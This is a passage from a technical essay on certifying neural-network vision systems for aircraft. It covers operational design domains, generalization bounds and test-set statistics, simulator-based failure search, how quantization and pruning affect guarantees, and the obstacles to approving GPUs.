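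The remedy works only for conditions that someone has identified. For example, Daedalean's list for landing doesn't include an insect on the lens, although the limit on sharpness might catch a large one. Similarly, nobody had anticipated the traffic cone that a network mistook for a helicopter.

If developers could draw flights at random from real operations, unnamed conditions would appear in the data in roughly their true proportions. But the company picks the airports, pilots and days for its data collection flights. On these flights, for instance, the aircraft usually approached with its wings level, while the training program had randomly rotated the images. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute a slight systematic error in two of the extractor's outputs to this difference. Even random flights would probably miss very rare conditions. A condition that occurs on one approach in 10,000 has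 a 96% chance of not appearing in 370 approaches.

### Later attempts to define the domain

EASA's later guidance uses two terms where the two reports mostly use one. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions for the learned component in finer detail, including each parameter's distribution as well as its range. (Car makers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle.) According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), EASA wants the ODD to provide "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data". Requiring developers to state the distributions closes a gap in the earlier work, at least on paper.

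EASA doesn't say how to find the parameters of an operational design domain (ODD). The 2025 preprint proposes that developers describe the users and scenarios, set the operational domain, divide the system into functions, derive the ODD for the function that uses learning, and then consider which inputs the component needs. They build the domain from a hierarchy of scenery, environment and moving objects, and write each limit as an entry in a table. When tested on pyCASX, a collision avoidance program that uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice, the procedure produced a more detailed ODD than others had produced for the same task. However, each dimension of that domain is already one of the few numbers the networks take as input, whereas a camera image has millions of pixels and no separate input for weather or terrain. The revised version, *Formulating a Learning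 Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), still finds only limited guidance on how to translate assumptions about the whole system into requirements on the learned part.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) starts from the data that a component will receive. It sorts these data into categories and examines what each category requires of the model and the rest of the system. Its example is the flight envelope, the combinations of conditions such as speed and altitude in which an aircraft can fly. The possible speeds change with altitude, and a list of separate ranges doesn't capture that relationship. The same problem arises with the landing system's limits on height and distance.

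EASA also commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), partly to find methods for checking completeness and representativeness. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024, and EASA puts its budget at €1.475 million. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect the two properties, reviewed over 80 sources and tried the most promising methods, first on small data sets and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones.

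*MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) reports that no method it tested could isolate even a subset of the factors, partly because hardly any had been designed to measure completeness or representativeness. The methods gave some useful information about tables and images but nothing helpful about speech. No single tool is enough, and an expert still has to interpret the results. The report recommends using the ODD to plan data collection and then using the trained model's mistakes to improve the data. That is sensible for the training set, but if a team also adds images to the test set because the model failed on them, the test set is no longer a fair sample.

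Later work on runway detection shows how hard it is to get a domain right. LARD is a public collection of runway images that several research groups have used in work on certification. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Airbus, Thales and French research institutes, identifies two faults in the first version. Picking aircraft positions within a cone had produced unrealistic approaches. The collection also contained only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

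In the new version, the permitted bank depends on the distance. An aircraft may bank up to 30° between 4,500 and 6,000 metres from the runway, 15° between 2,500 and 4,500 metres, and 10° closer in. Daedalean's landing system allows 30° over its entire range, which ends at about 3,700 metres, so its domain includes many combinations of distance and bank that the newer one rules out. A wider domain is safer if the network has learned to handle it, but it spreads the same number of images over more situations. Bougacha and colleagues added a band of cases just outside their limits, since aircraft can exceed them, and split the airports evenly between the training and test sets.

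The researchers drew positions evenly from the permitted ranges, ten for each of the three distance segments on each runway, rather than trying to reproduce how often each approach occurs. Their software can also accept recorded flight paths. They then discarded about a quarter of the planned images, some because the simulated camera was inside a hillside. Airports in mountains probably lost more images than others, which would make the remaining set less representative of places where approaches are difficult. All the images show good weather because some of the image sources cannot simulate anything else, but Daedalean's landing system is supposed to work in visibility as low as 4 kilometres.

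## Bounding the error on images never seen

Even perfectly representative data leave a generalization gap between a network's error on its training images and its error on new ones. A generalization bound is a proven limit on that gap, which holds if the new images come from the same distribution as the training images. In slides from November 2020, EASA called this guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance.

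### What the guarantee covers

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all networks that training could have produced, for instance every possible setting of the weights in one design. For a data set $D$ of $n$ images, a typical bound has this form:

$$\Pr_{D\sim\mathcal{X}^n}\Big[\text{for every }\hat f\in\mathcal{F}:\; E_{out}(\hat f,m)\le E_{in}(\hat f,D,m)+\varepsilon\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ shrinks with more images. It grows with a larger set $\mathcal{F}$ or a smaller $\delta$.

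The probability is over the random drawing of the data set. If $\delta = 0.001$ and a thousand teams each collect $n$ images in the same random way and train a network on them, then on average at most one team will have a network whose real error exceeds the limit because of unlucky data. That team will have no way of knowing it. Once a team has its data and its network, the real error is a fixed, unknown number, and the limit is either right or wrong.

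The 99.9% is therefore confidence in the procedure, not the share of images that the network gets right or the chance that a flight goes well. The bound also cannot guarantee how a single flight will go, because it limits only the average error over all images. A landing approach yields about 540 images, so the same 1% error rate could mean about five bad images scattered through every approach, which the tracking software can probably bridge, or one approach in a hundred that goes wrong from the first image to the last.

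### The VC bound

Cima and colleagues give one bound in full, the classical one by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis (VC). It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a runway. It measures the richness of $\mathcal{F}$ by the VC-dimension $d_{vc}$, the size of the largest set of inputs that the members of $\mathcal{F}$ can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines that divide a sheet of paper into a "yes" side and a "no" side can produce all eight possible labellings of three points in a triangle. They cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points, so their VC-dimension is 3. If the networks in a class can reproduce any labelling of a million training images, even a nonsensical one, a perfect score on those images proves little about performance on new ones.

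With probability greater than $1-\delta$ over all data sets of size $|D|$, the generalization gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_{vc}\cdot\log\left(2|D|/d_{vc}\right)+\log(1/\delta)}{|D|}}$$

For the VC-dimension of a neural network, Cima and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Bartlett and colleagues. It covers networks with $W$ weights, $L$ layers and ReLU activations, simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For these,

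$$d_{vc}=O(W L\log W)$$

The $O$ means "up to a constant factor". Bartlett and colleagues also constructed networks whose VC-dimension grows almost this fast, so a sharper proof could not reduce the estimate by much.

Take a network with 100,000 weights and 10 layers, which is small for computer vision, and set the constant to 1. With natural logarithms, the VC-dimension is $100{,}000\times10\times11.5$, or about 11.5 million. With 100 million independent images, the bound is

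$$\sqrt{\frac{11.5\text{ million}\times\log(17.4)}{100\text{ million}}}\approx0.57$$

The term with $\delta$ is too small to matter here. A network that answered every training image correctly could still be wrong on 57% of new ones, which is worse than tossing a coin. Theorists call a bound vacuous when it guarantees nothing we wouldn't know without it, and this one is vacuous for any practical purpose. The usual textbook version adds 1 to the logarithm and gives 0.67.

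The developers would need about 1.4 trillion images to bring the margin down to 0.01, and a camera taking six a second would have to run for more than 7,000 years to collect them. Daedalean had 200,000 real images for its landing system. The formula does not apply to a data set that small, because the logarithm becomes negative.

### Why the training method drops out

Cima and colleagues point out that the VC bound does not depend on how the team trained the network, including which optimizer it used and how many passes it made through the data. The reason is easiest to see in a simpler proof, which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also gives.

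Start with one network that somebody fixed before seeing any data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, the chance that its real error exceeds its error on $n$ images by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Now take a finite set of $|\mathcal{F}|$ networks. The chance that the data mislead about at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, $|\mathcal{F}|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

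$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}|+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This margin holds for all the networks at once. It therefore holds for whichever one the team ends up with, however it got there.

The set $\mathcal{F}$ is finite on a computer. With 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, there are at most $2^{3{,}200{,}000}$ different networks, so $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is at most about 2.2 million. For 100 million images, the margin is 0.11. This crude count gives a smaller margin than the VC bound, which shows how loose the VC bound is, but 0.11 is still far too large for an aircraft.

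A guarantee for every network in the set has to hold for the worst one, and the set includes networks that have memorised the training images and do no better than chance on other images. Ordinary training seldom produces such a network when the labels are sensible, but a bound that doesn't depend on training still has to cover it.

Cima and colleagues note that the bound covers only networks in the set for which the team calculated it, so a network of another design isn't covered even if its training score is equally good. The bound also depends on the number of rounds of training and validation, but not on what happens in them. Trying 50 designs of similar size, for example, adds $\log 50$, or about 4, to the 2.2 million. When a problem has a single lowest point that an optimizer is sure to approach, one can limit the error from the number of steps taken. For neural networks, which lack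 this property, Cima and colleagues suggest that a training record in which the errors fall smoothly could serve as a sanity check in the safety argument.

### Counting errors on a test set

The developers fix the final network before they run it on the test set. The set $\mathcal{F}$ then has one member, $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is zero, and the margin is

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

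With 100,000 independent test images and 99.9% confidence, the network's real error rate is at most about 0.6 percentage points above its test error rate. If it errs on 1% of the test images, its real error rate is below about 1.6%. This bound does not depend on the number of weights in the network.

For the example network and a margin of 0.01 at 99.9% confidence, the methods so far require these numbers of images:

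| Method | Independent images needed |
|---|---|
| VC bound | 1.4 trillion |
| Counting all networks with 32-bit weights | 11 billion |
| Counting all networks with 8-bit weights | 2.8 billion |
| Test set and one fixed network | 35,000 |

Higher confidence widens the margin only a little, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. With 100,000 test images, going from 99.9% to 99.9999999% confidence raises the margin from 0.006 to 0.010. Making the margin ten times smaller at the same confidence takes a hundred times as many images.

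Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the error on each image lies between 0 and 1. If the error is measured in pixels and can reach 1,000, the margin is a thousand times larger, or 6 pixels. Developers can avoid this by setting a tolerance, say 5 pixels, and counting the images whose error exceeds it.

For very rare errors, Hoeffding's inequality wastes data, and a simpler calculation does better. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent images contain no error at all is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% when

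$$n\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p = 1/10,000, a team needs about 30,000 images without a failure. With one failure it needs about 4.7/p images, or 47,000, and with two about 6.3/p, or 63,000. If the team used Hoeffding's inequality instead, it would need 150 million.

All of these figures assume independent images, but images from the same approach are not independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, matching 100,000 independent images takes about 5.5 million real ones, from some 10,000 approaches. Counting whole approaches may be more honest. If all of Daedalean's roughly 370 approaches had been test data and none had failed, they would have shown, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.8% per approach. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 approaches without a failure, or some 4,500 flight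 hours at the pace of its Florida flights.

### The cost of looking twice

The small margin of error from a test set depends on fixing the network before testing. Cima and colleagues allow a team to evaluate several models on the test set under careful control. If the team fixes 100 candidates beforehand, tests them all and keeps the best, the formula for finite sets gives a margin of only 0.008 on 100,000 images, up from 0.006 for a single model.

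The margin is wider if the team uses each test result to decide what to build next, because it is then in effect training on the test set. If the team learns only whether each model passed, each test has two possible results. Over 100 rounds, it could have ended up testing about $2^{100}$ models, and the bound has to cover all of them, so the margin becomes 0.02. If the team sees the exact score each time, there are 100,001 possible results per round and the margin rises to about 0.08.

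These are worst cases, and errors in practice may be smaller. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet, a public set of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. The models' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, which Recht and colleagues attributed to slightly harder images rather than repeated testing. If the same holds for cameras on aircraft, a subtle change in the images is a bigger danger than a team checking its test results too often. But a certification authority cannot assume this, and guarding against repeated testing takes little effort. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, a paper from Xwing, proposes that a separate certification team keep part of the data from every collection campaign. Developers submit a model and receive its results without seeing the images.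 Each result still gives them some information about the images, so the certification team should also count the submissions.

### Bounds for the network that training produced

Two families of bounds try to avoid needing a test set or a single margin large enough for every network in the class. Both give some networks a smaller margin than others.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") work with distributions over weights. Before seeing the data, the team chooses a prior distribution $P$, for example random weights near the starting point of training. Afterwards it chooses a second distribution $Q$, usually the trained weights plus some random noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, every choice of $Q$ satisfies

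$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat f\sim Q}\big[E_{out}\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat f\sim Q}\big[E_{in}\big]+\sqrt{\frac{KL(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $KL(Q\,\|\,P)$, which measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, replaces $\log|\mathcal{F}|$. If training moved the weights only a little, the margin is small. More noise also brings $Q$ closer to $P$, but the noisy network will make more mistakes. The bound is therefore useful for networks that still work well when their weights change slightly. However, the guarantee covers a network that draws new random weights for each image, which no one proposes to use in an aircraft.

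Compression bounds start from the length of the shortest description of the trained network. The team fixes a coding scheme before seeing the data. If the trained network then takes $b$ bits to write down, the margin is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network that has learned a simple rule may compress well, unlike one that has memorised its images. But with 200,000 independent images and 99.9% confidence, even a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has a margin of about 0.13. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would require compressing the whole network to 48 bits.

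Compression also changes the network slightly, and the guarantee applies to the compressed version. This matters less in aviation than elsewhere, because developers may have to simplify the network anyway to run it on an aircraft's computer, and they could fly the compressed version. Otherwise they would need to know how often the two versions disagree, which they can measure on fresh, unlabelled images. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) likewise derives its bounds from surrogates, stand-in models whose error one can certify.

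Cima and colleagues mention both families. They note that these methods require extra steps during or after training, but that the final bound still depends on the result of those steps, not on how they were carried out. They say that a guarantee can come from complexity bounds (those based on the richness of the class or the complexity of the data), from testing, or from a combination, and they don't rank these options. Their process needs a test set in any case. Given the figures above, the bound for a network of the size that vision requires almost certainly has to come from the test set.

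### Are complexity bounds any use for large networks?

Critics of the theoretical approach think the problem goes deeper than loose constants. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with randomly assigned labels, and the networks learned the labels anyway. The same designs did well on new images when trained on correct labels. A measure of what a design *could* fit is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why one network generalizes and the other doesn't. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls parameter counting "often vacuous" for modern deep networks. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same criticism of bounds built on uniform measures of complexity, many of which grow exponentially with a network's depth or the size of its weights.

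One reply is that newer bounds are no longer vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reviews the progress. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained useful PAC-Bayes bounds by choosing $Q$ to minimise the bound. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used compression to extend such results to networks trained on ImageNet. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues combined compression with further training and obtained useful bounds for language models such as GPT-2. These results show that theory can produce a meaningful bound for a large network. But they apply to randomised or compressed versions, as Than and Phan point out, and a good bound on the altered network need not carry over to the original.

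Than and Phan claim to have removed this restriction. They divide the space of possible images into regions and count the training images in each. From these counts and the training error, they calculate a limit on the real error without altering the network. They tested the method on 30 networks trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, the largest with 600 million parameters, and none of the limits was vacuous. For one large network with an error of 0.2 on validation images, the limit was 0.3.

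I doubt the theorem as printed, and a certification authority should too, because it covers any model, however the model depends on the training data. If it were right, it would be just what EASA and Daedalean need.

Consider a model that stores the 1.2 million training images with their labels and calls every other image a goldfish. Its training error is zero, but it is wrong on about 99.9% of new images. With 1,000 equally filled regions, the formula still limits its error to about 0.45, at 98% confidence, so the theorem must need a further condition that excludes such models. Applying the formula to images not used in training avoids the problem, but Hoeffding's inequality is then simpler and tighter. With 50,000 such images and an error of 0.2 on them, it gives a limit of about 0.21.

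Other recent results are more modest. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) uses networks trained with differential privacy, a method that adds noise so that no single example can affect the outcome much. Such a network can memorise very little, and the resulting limits are useful even for networks with far more weights than training examples. The method was demonstrated on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* claims the first bounds of their kind for realistic deep networks. These bounds depend on the individual trained network instead of the whole class. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) studies an oddity of PAC-Bayes bounds: doubling the weights leading into a unit of a ReLU network and halving those leading out changes the bound but not the network's outputs. It examines whether developers can use this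 freedom to get a tighter limit. None of these results comes close to covering 12-megapixel camera images at an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

A second reply is that the bounds work well enough for smaller networks. EASA's MLEAP project tested this by updating the 2020 report's classification of bounds and computing several of them, first for small networks that classify pictures of clothing and then for its aviation tasks. Galibert and colleagues report that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and gave some confidence that the behaviour seen on test data would persist. For deep networks the bounds were "inconclusive". The methods also behaved differently across network designs, so conclusions about one design did not carry over to others.

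The project also found that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalization, so a team that chose the network with the better bound would tend to get the one that does worse on new data. This weakens the common argument that a loose bound can at least show which design is safer.

Complexity bounds have some advantages over a test set. They need no separate data, they remain valid however often the team switches models within the class, and a team can calculate some of them before training. The MLEAP consortium proposes using them at that stage to estimate how much data a project needs. This is reasonable for a small network, but for the example above the estimate would be 1.4 trillion images, which is impractical.

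Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, close analysis of the errors, and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to attach a range to each output, wide enough to contain the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's full report, adds that real applications often violate the assumption that training and test data share a distribution. Without that assumption, neither complexity bounds nor test-set estimates are reliable. EASA says it included the project's first findings in the second issue of its machine learning guidance.

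### Searching for failures in a simulator

A test set of feasible size can't demonstrate very low failure rates, and Xwing's 2023 proposal is meant to get around this. Its example is a landing system much like Daedalean's, where a network finds the corners of the runway. The safety analysis assigned the runway detector level C and allowed it at most one failure in 10,000 approaches. Xwing's test set held 3,488 images from nine flights. Even if all the images had been independent and the network had made no mistakes, they could not have demonstrated a failure rate below about 1 in 1,200.

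The engineers therefore use a statistical verifier, an algorithm called Bayesian safety validation that one of them had helped to develop. It works like this:

1. The team describes the operating conditions by a few parameters and states how likely each value is. The example has two, the angle of descent (usually near 3°) and the distance to the runway (up to 4 nautical miles).
2. A simulator produces an image for one combination of values. The network processes it, and the program records success or failure.
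3. The program fits a surrogate to the results so far. This is a smooth function, quick to calculate, that predicts the chance of failure at every combination.
4. It uses the surrogate to choose the next combination to try, concentrating on the boundary between success and failure, and returns to step 2.
5. At the end, it estimates the total probability of failure from the surrogate, weighting each combination by how likely it is in operation.

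The verifier treats the network as a black box, so the network's size and design don't matter. The Xwing engineers say that formal verifiers, which prove that no small change to the pixels can alter an output, are too slow for networks of this size. Changes in individual pixels are also an odd way to describe what goes wrong on an approach, where distance and weather matter more.

For the sake of the example, the engineers stopped after 33 rounds, when the estimated probability of failure was 0.0058, or 58 times the target. They explained that an applicant could then use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which in their example would bring the estimate below the target. The applicant could also improve the network, as long as its developers are told only the general nature of the failures and do not train on the failed images.

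The verifier needs so few images because it assumes that the network behaves similarly under similar conditions. Without that assumption, a perfect score on 33 images would support, at best, a claim that the failure rate is below about 9%. The assumption is plausible for distance, since a runway gets gradually harder to see from farther away, but less so for something like the position of a shadow. The method also finds only failures that depend on the chosen parameters, and there were only two, compared with more than ten on Daedalean's list. If the simulator's images differ from real ones, the estimate will be wrong by an unknown amount. The Xwing engineers write that the verifier converges on an accurate estimate and closes the certification gap, but this has yet to be shown for a real landing system.

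The requirement also applies to a whole approach, whereas the program draws one distance at a time and so estimates the chance of failure at a random moment. An aircraft on approach passes through every distance in the range, so a detector that always failed between 3.9 and 4 nautical miles would fail on every approach. The estimate would still be tiny, because the program rarely draws a distance that large.

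Xwing makes the problem easier in another way, which its engineers call "healthy" overfitting. They train the network on all 65 airports that the company's cargo aircraft use, plus alternates. The network then processes new images of runways that were in its training data, which Daedalean's results suggest is far easier than processing images of new runways. The company would have to collect data and repeat the verification before flying to a new airport, much as airlines already need an approved procedure for each instrument approach.

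The engineers also suggest flying some of the combinations that the verifier selected and comparing the real images with the simulated ones. Most of these combinations lie near the failure boundary, where a flaw in the simulator would change the estimate most. A few dozen flights could reveal such a flaw but could not confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000.

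## Keeping the guarantee when the network moves to flight hardware

A test result applies to one fixed network, but the network that flies is rarely the one that came out of training. Cima and colleagues call the computers and software used to train a network the learning environment, and those that run it in the aircraft the inference environment. The training computer must process millions of images and calculate how to adjust every weight, but it need not be fast or very reliable, provided that someone notices the errors. The flight computer only calculates the network's outputs, but it must finish each image on time, in heat and cold, and the developers need evidence that it will.

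Teams usually train on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), sometimes rented from a cloud provider, with free software such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. Nobody can be fully sure that these machines compute correctly. In April 2021, TensorFlow contained more than 9,500 C++ files and 3,000 Python files, and it relies on drivers and libraries whose source code may be secret.

To move a network, the team exports it as a graph, a list of mathematical operations with their weights, in a neutral format such as ONNX. The graph is mathematically unambiguous, but two programs that execute it can still produce different results because they may handle image edges or a setting differently. Some operations also have to change. For example, dropout switches off random parts of a network during training but must be off in flight.

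Even the order of additions can change the result, because a computer rounds after each step. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, since the format holds only about seven significant digits.

### Rounding weights and removing them

Developers often simplify the network as well, to make it fast enough. Quantization replaces the usual 32-bit numbers with coarser ones, typically 8-bit integers. This cuts the memory for 100 million weights from 400 megabytes to 100, and some flight hardware handles integers much faster or handles nothing else. A common recipe turns a number $x$ into an integer by

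$$Q(x)=\mathrm{round}(x/s)-z,\qquad s=\frac{\beta-\alpha}{2^n-1}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the ends of the range to cover, $n$ is the number of bits and $z$ shifts the result. If the range runs from −1.28 to 1.27 and $n$ is 8, then $s$ is 0.01 and $z$ can be zero. The number 0.304 becomes 30, which stands for 0.30. The number 1.9 lies outside the range and becomes 127, which stands for 1.27.

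The range is easy to choose for the weights, which are fixed, but the values passed between layers depend on the image. In dynamic quantization, the computer calculates a new range for every input, which takes time. In static quantization, developers run representative images through the network beforehand and set the range from the values it produces. Gaps in those images can then cause new errors. If no image in the set shows a low sun and a low sun produces values of 1.9, the flight computer will cut these to 1.27 without warning.

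Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. Some accuracy may still be lost, but the loss occurs before the final test.

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. A team trains a large network, scores its weights or filters, deletes those with the lowest scores, briefly retrains the rest, and repeats. Cima and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Li and colleagues, who cut about 30% of the calculations from two image networks without a significant loss of accuracy. One network's error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. Smaller networks are also easier to analyse formally.

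Pruning resembles the removal of unused code, which DO-178C encourages, except that a weight with a low score still has some effect and the extra training changes all the remaining weights. Cima and colleagues leave open whether the comparison holds.

### Three strengths of equivalence

Let $\hat f$ be the trained network and $T\hat f$ the version that flies, where $T$ stands for everything that happened in between. Cima and colleagues set out three conditions, from strongest to weakest:

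1. The two are identical on every input: $(T\hat f)(x)=\hat f(x)$ for all $x$ in $X$.
2. They differ by less than a small margin on every input: $m\big(\hat f(x),(T\hat f)(x)\big)<\varepsilon$ for all $x$ in $X$.
3. They agree or are close on average over operations: $\Pr_{\mathcal{X}}\big[(T\hat f)(x)=\hat f(x)\big]>1-\varepsilon'$, or $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{X}}\big[m(\hat f(x),(T\hat f)(x))\big]<\varepsilon$.

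Under the first condition, everything that the team has shown about the trained network also holds for the flying one. Under the second, if $m$ is an ordinary distance,

$$E_{out}(T\hat f,m)\le E_{out}(\hat f,m)+\varepsilon$$

If a network is off by 5 pixels on average and its outputs move by less than half a pixel on the flight hardware, it will be off by less than 5.5 pixels on average. The third condition gives the same inequality because it limits the average distance, and the out-of-sample error is an average too. The second condition also protects individual images. Under the third, all the differences could fall in one kind of image, such as dark images whose faint details round to zero.

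The first two often cannot be achieved. A 512 by 512 pixel tile with three colour values per pixel can take $256^{786{,}432}$ forms, so a team could not try them all and would need a proof. Rounding usually prevents continuous outputs from being identical, and repeated pruning and retraining leave no simple relation between the old network and the new one. The trained network also exists only as a program in the learning environment, where it is hard to prove what the hardware computes.

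Closeness between the two networks' outputs may also be the wrong thing to prove. If the software keeps only boxes that score above 0.5, a change from 0.501 to 0.499 removes an aircraft from the detections.

The third condition is the easiest to check, because the team can run both versions on a sample of unlabeled images. Comparing error rates is not enough, because two networks with similar rates can make their errors on different images. At the rates in Li's experiment, the network would make 675 errors on 10,000 test images before pruning and 660 after. If the two versions made their errors on entirely different images, they would disagree on 1,335 of them.

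Some researchers still aim for something like the first condition, but over fewer development steps. In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) start from a network that is already trained and optimised. They want to describe its function formally and produce code that preserves the meaning of that description. This keeps the kind of tracing that DO-178C requires, but they work on single-core processors, which limits the size of the network.

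### Measuring the error again

Cima and colleagues get round the problem by leaving the old guarantee behind. Since the bounds hold however a team arrived at its network, the team can run the flying version on the flight computer, measure $E_{in}(T\hat f,D,m)$ there, and calculate a new guarantee from the result. They suggest this order of work:

1. Carry out any pruning or quantization that needs extra training during the original training.
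2. Test the trained network in the learning environment and study how it behaves.
3. Convert it for the flight computer and assess the effect, for instance with one of the three conditions. This is mostly for traceability.
4. On the flight computer, verify whatever the team could not show earlier or could not carry over, and explain any difference between the errors there and in training.

With this approach, a flaw in the training software matters much less. If a faulty GPU produced poor weights, the errors would show up when the flight computer ran those weights on the data. The guarantee also still rests on the same carefully collected datasets, since the team uses them to measure the new error.

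The flight computer must carry out the network's calculations correctly and in the same way every time. The guarantee is about a mathematical function, so the argument for it fails if the processor gives different answers when hot.

The bound must also fit the new class of networks. For the network with 100,000 weights, 8-bit rounding leaves at most $2^{800{,}000}$ possibilities. If the team then removes half the weights, storing the remaining values takes 400,000 bits, and recording which weights it kept takes up to 100,000 more. For a margin of 0.01, the counting bound would then require about 1.7 billion independent images, down from 2.8 billion. Simplifying the network helps, as Cima and colleagues expect, but the number of images required is still far too large.

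Speed is another problem, because flight computers are not built to process large collections of images. At six images a second, processing Daedalean's 200,000 real images would take about nine hours, and 100 million altered variants would take more than six months. A guarantee from a test set avoids both difficulties, and a test set of 35,000 images takes about 1.6 hours. But the team must count every rounding scheme it tries on those images when calculating the guarantee.

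A test of this size can still miss a rare fault in the conversion. Suppose an error in the software for the flight chip corrupts the output for one tile in 100,000. A test on 35,000 independent tiles would miss it 70% of the time, yet in a traffic detector that processes 54 tiles six times a second, the fault would occur about every five minutes.

Quantization helps somewhat, because integer additions give the same total in any order as long as nothing overflows. The flight chip should therefore exactly match a simple reference program for the same 8-bit network. The chip can process a million tiles in under an hour, and the comparison needs no labels. Any steps that still use floating-point arithmetic would have to match within a tolerance.

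### When tools need qualification

Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool (show that they can rely on it) if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output as the standard prescribes. The rigor required depends on the software's assurance level and the harm the tool could do. It is greatest for a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, because such a tool could insert an error, while a testing tool can only fail to detect one.

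Training software could fall into the strictest qualification case, because the weights it produces will run on the aircraft. Cima and colleagues think this software might be impossible to qualify, for the same reasons that the learning environment is hard to vouch for. They argue that extensive tests of the network before and after it moves to flight hardware might change what is required, but they give no general answer on whether qualification is necessary.

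The need to qualify TensorFlow depends on whether a statistical test counts as checking its output. Reviewers can check a compiled program against each of its requirements, but a test set shows only that a set of weights gives the right answer often enough. If an authority accepts the statistical test, most of the qualification burden moves to the program that runs the test images through the network on the flight computer and counts the errors. That program is small and conventional, so it should be much easier to qualify than TensorFlow.

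### Why graphics processors are hard to approve

Cima and colleagues roughly estimate that a network detecting objects in 12-megapixel images six times a second needs on the order of 10 trillion operations a second for each camera, or about 140,000 per pixel. The report's appendix on graphics processors gives 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second for Daedalean's own products, and the company later cited a minimum of one trillion.

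Conventional processors fall far short of even the lowest figure, a trillion operations a second. The last PowerPC processor that aviation suppliers could certify had four cores running at 1.6 gigahertz, so one core would have to perform 625 operations in every clock cycle to reach that rate. According to Mobility Engineering's *The Future of Avionics*, developers may have to disable up to three of the four cores because they cannot sufficiently control how the cores interfere with one another. Cima and colleagues still prefer ordinary processors for the tracking software, which needs much less computing power.

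GPUs have the speed, but EASA's guidance on airborne electronics, AMC 20-152A, asks for information that their makers don't publish. In the appendix, Daedalean compares GPUs with that guidance and reports these obstacles:

- Manufacturers replace their designs every few years, so few mature. They often fix faults silently in a driver and release no list of known ones.
- They treat the equivalent of a user manual as a trade secret. Daedalean partly reverse-engineered an open-source driver, but could not get the information to finish the work even after signing the legal agreements.
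- The chips run hidden programs of their own. One AMD design loads about 650 kilobytes of them, which control its power use and the scheduling of work.
- A chip may change its speed with temperature and voltage. The traffic detector must work from −15 to 55 °C, and for short periods from −20 to 70 °C.
- Makers sell chips with faulty regions switched off. Two chips sold as the same product can therefore take different times over the same calculation, which makes it hard to prove that an image will always be ready on time.

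EASA's guidance on multi-core processors, which was still a draft when Daedalean wrote the appendix, assumes that each program stays on the core it started on. But a GPU constantly distributes thousands of small tasks among its cores. Daedalean concedes that this is more predictable than it sounds, because the tasks all run the same short program on different data, so engineers could measure and model the timing. It says that meeting the multi-core guidance "is not infeasible, but it's a hard problem to solve".

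These are Daedalean's views from May 2021, when the company already favoured another kind of chip. But the main text, which EASA's staff also signed, also states that the hardware guidance does not fully cover GPUs and that trade secrets make it difficult for outsiders to produce the evidence. Daedalean expected little change, since aviation buys too few chips to give manufacturers a reason to disclose their trade secrets.

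### The chip that Daedalean built

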